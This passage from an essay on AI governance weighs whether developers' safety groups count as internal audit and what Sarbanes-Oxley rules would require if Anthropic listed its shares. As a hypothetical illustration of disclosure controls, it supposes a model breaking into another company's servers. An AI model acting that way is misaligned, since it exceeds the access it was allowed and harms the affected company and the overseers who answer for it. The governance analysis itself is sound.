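Companies revise these documents often, and Anthropic has since replaced its 2025 policy. The table therefore shows how they thought about internal checks before the accord, which makes it a useful baseline for judging what they announce by December 31.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence about a model and recommends what to do. This can be very useful, but it makes the group part of the release decision, so the group is not internal audit. The board would have to ask somebody else whether the group had read the evidence properly. The same is true of Google DeepMind's councils. A bank would put both in the second line, or in the first if their members also run research.

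Anthropic's 2025 policy came closer to an audit. The company committed to an outside review, about once a year, of whether it had followed the policy's main procedures, and to more frequent internal reviews of the same kind. The policy didn't name the internal reviewers or specify whether they were independent of the officer in charge of it. If they worked for that officer, the internal reviews were closer to management's self-assessment than to internal audit.

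Microsoft refers to internal audit most clearly, but only once, and only to procedures it already had. The reference doesn't show whether an auditor has ever examined an AI safety commitment, or what the auditor found. Alphabet and Meta are also large listed companies with the usual audit functions, and their internal auditors may well review AI controls too, but an outsider can't tell without a published audit plan or a statement from the board. Microsoft didn't sign the White House accord, so it is under no promise to meet the December deadline.

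Each of the six companies could make its position clear in a few sentences without revealing secrets about its models. It would need to name the person who leads its audits, say who can dismiss that person, and list the safety commitments the audit team tested in the past year.

### What a stock market listing would change

Anthropic plans to sell its shares to the public. Basu, citing Reuters, reports that the company's leaked prospectus describes a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warns investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A listing would bring Anthropic under Sarbanes-Oxley. Its chief executive and chief financial officer would have to certify its annual and quarterly reports, and management would have to assess its financial controls every year, starting with the second annual report after the listing.

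Anthropic's revenue is far too high for Congress's exemption for emerging growth companies, so under current rules an accounting firm would also have to attest to those controls once the company had been public for about a year. Its audit committee would have to consist entirely of independent directors within a year of listing. The company would need an internal audit function if it listed on the NYSE, but not on Nasdaq.

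The SEC's May 2026 proposal could postpone the attestation for five years. If Anthropic sold 5 percent of its shares at a valuation of $2 trillion, its publicly held shares would be worth $100 billion, 50 times the threshold at which the proposal would normally require attestation. It would still get the five-year delay because it would be newly listed. The exemption makes some sense for a young company with a small finance department, but it is hard to justify for one of the most valuable companies in the world.

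Even the full set of rules would leave out most safety controls, because Section 404 covers controls over financial reporting. The invented developer's employees, for example, used a dangerous model for 24 days without the required security. If no customer left, nobody sued and no money went missing, every figure in the developer's accounts would still be correct. Management and the accounting firm could both correctly call its financial controls effective.

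The boundary is less clear when somebody steals a model. Securities law defines financial controls to include those that prevent or detect the unauthorised taking of a company's assets, if the loss could materially affect the financial statements. A model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, may be the most valuable thing a developer owns. But companies generally record research spending as an expense when it occurs, so the balance sheet may show little or nothing for the weights. A thief could copy them and badly damage the company's prospects without making any figure in the financial statements wrong. An accounting firm could therefore leave the security of the weights outside its audit, even though investors would care more about it than about almost any supplier payment.

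Section 404 would cover some AI controls. If Anthropic let its own AI agents pay suppliers or make ledger entries, the company would have to control what those agents did, and its auditors would have to test the controls. After a serious incident, the finance department would also have to estimate the cost of lawsuits. The accounting firm would examine that estimate but would have no reason to ask whether the company could have prevented the incident.

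The rules on disclosure cover more than accounting. A listed company needs procedures, called "disclosure controls", to make sure that information it must disclose gets to the executives who sign its reports. If engineers knew that a model had broken into another company's servers and the finance chief didn't, the company might fail to tell investors about a material legal risk. Section 302 requires executives to certify that they have evaluated these controls. An internal auditor could test them by choosing several safety incidents and tracing how far up the company each was reported. But the controls are meant to keep investors informed, so a company could pass the test by disclosing a danger and doing nothing to reduce it. The warning in Anthropic's prospectus is a disclosure of this kind.

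Employees would get some new protection, with a similar limit. Section 301 requires audit committees to accept confidential, anonymous complaints from employees about accounting and auditing. Section 806 protects people who report suspected securities fraud. A safety researcher who complained that the company had misled investors about its tests might be covered, but one who complained only that the tests were too easy would probably have to rely on other laws, such as SB 53.

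Basu reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI would delay its own offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay might spare its managers some pressure from shareholders over release dates. It also postpones the certifications, the audit committee rules and the yearly assessment of financial controls, so OpenAI's outside investors may soon know less about how the company is run than Anthropic's do.

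A listed developer could easily extend internal audit from its accounts to its models. It would already have a chief audit executive, a charter and a reporting line to directors, and would mainly need to hire specialists and give them access. But the accounts might come first, because a newly listed company has to document and test hundreds of financial controls for the first time. A board that wanted safety audits during that period would have to give them their own budget, or the auditors would probably spend their time on financial controls, such as those over supplier payments.
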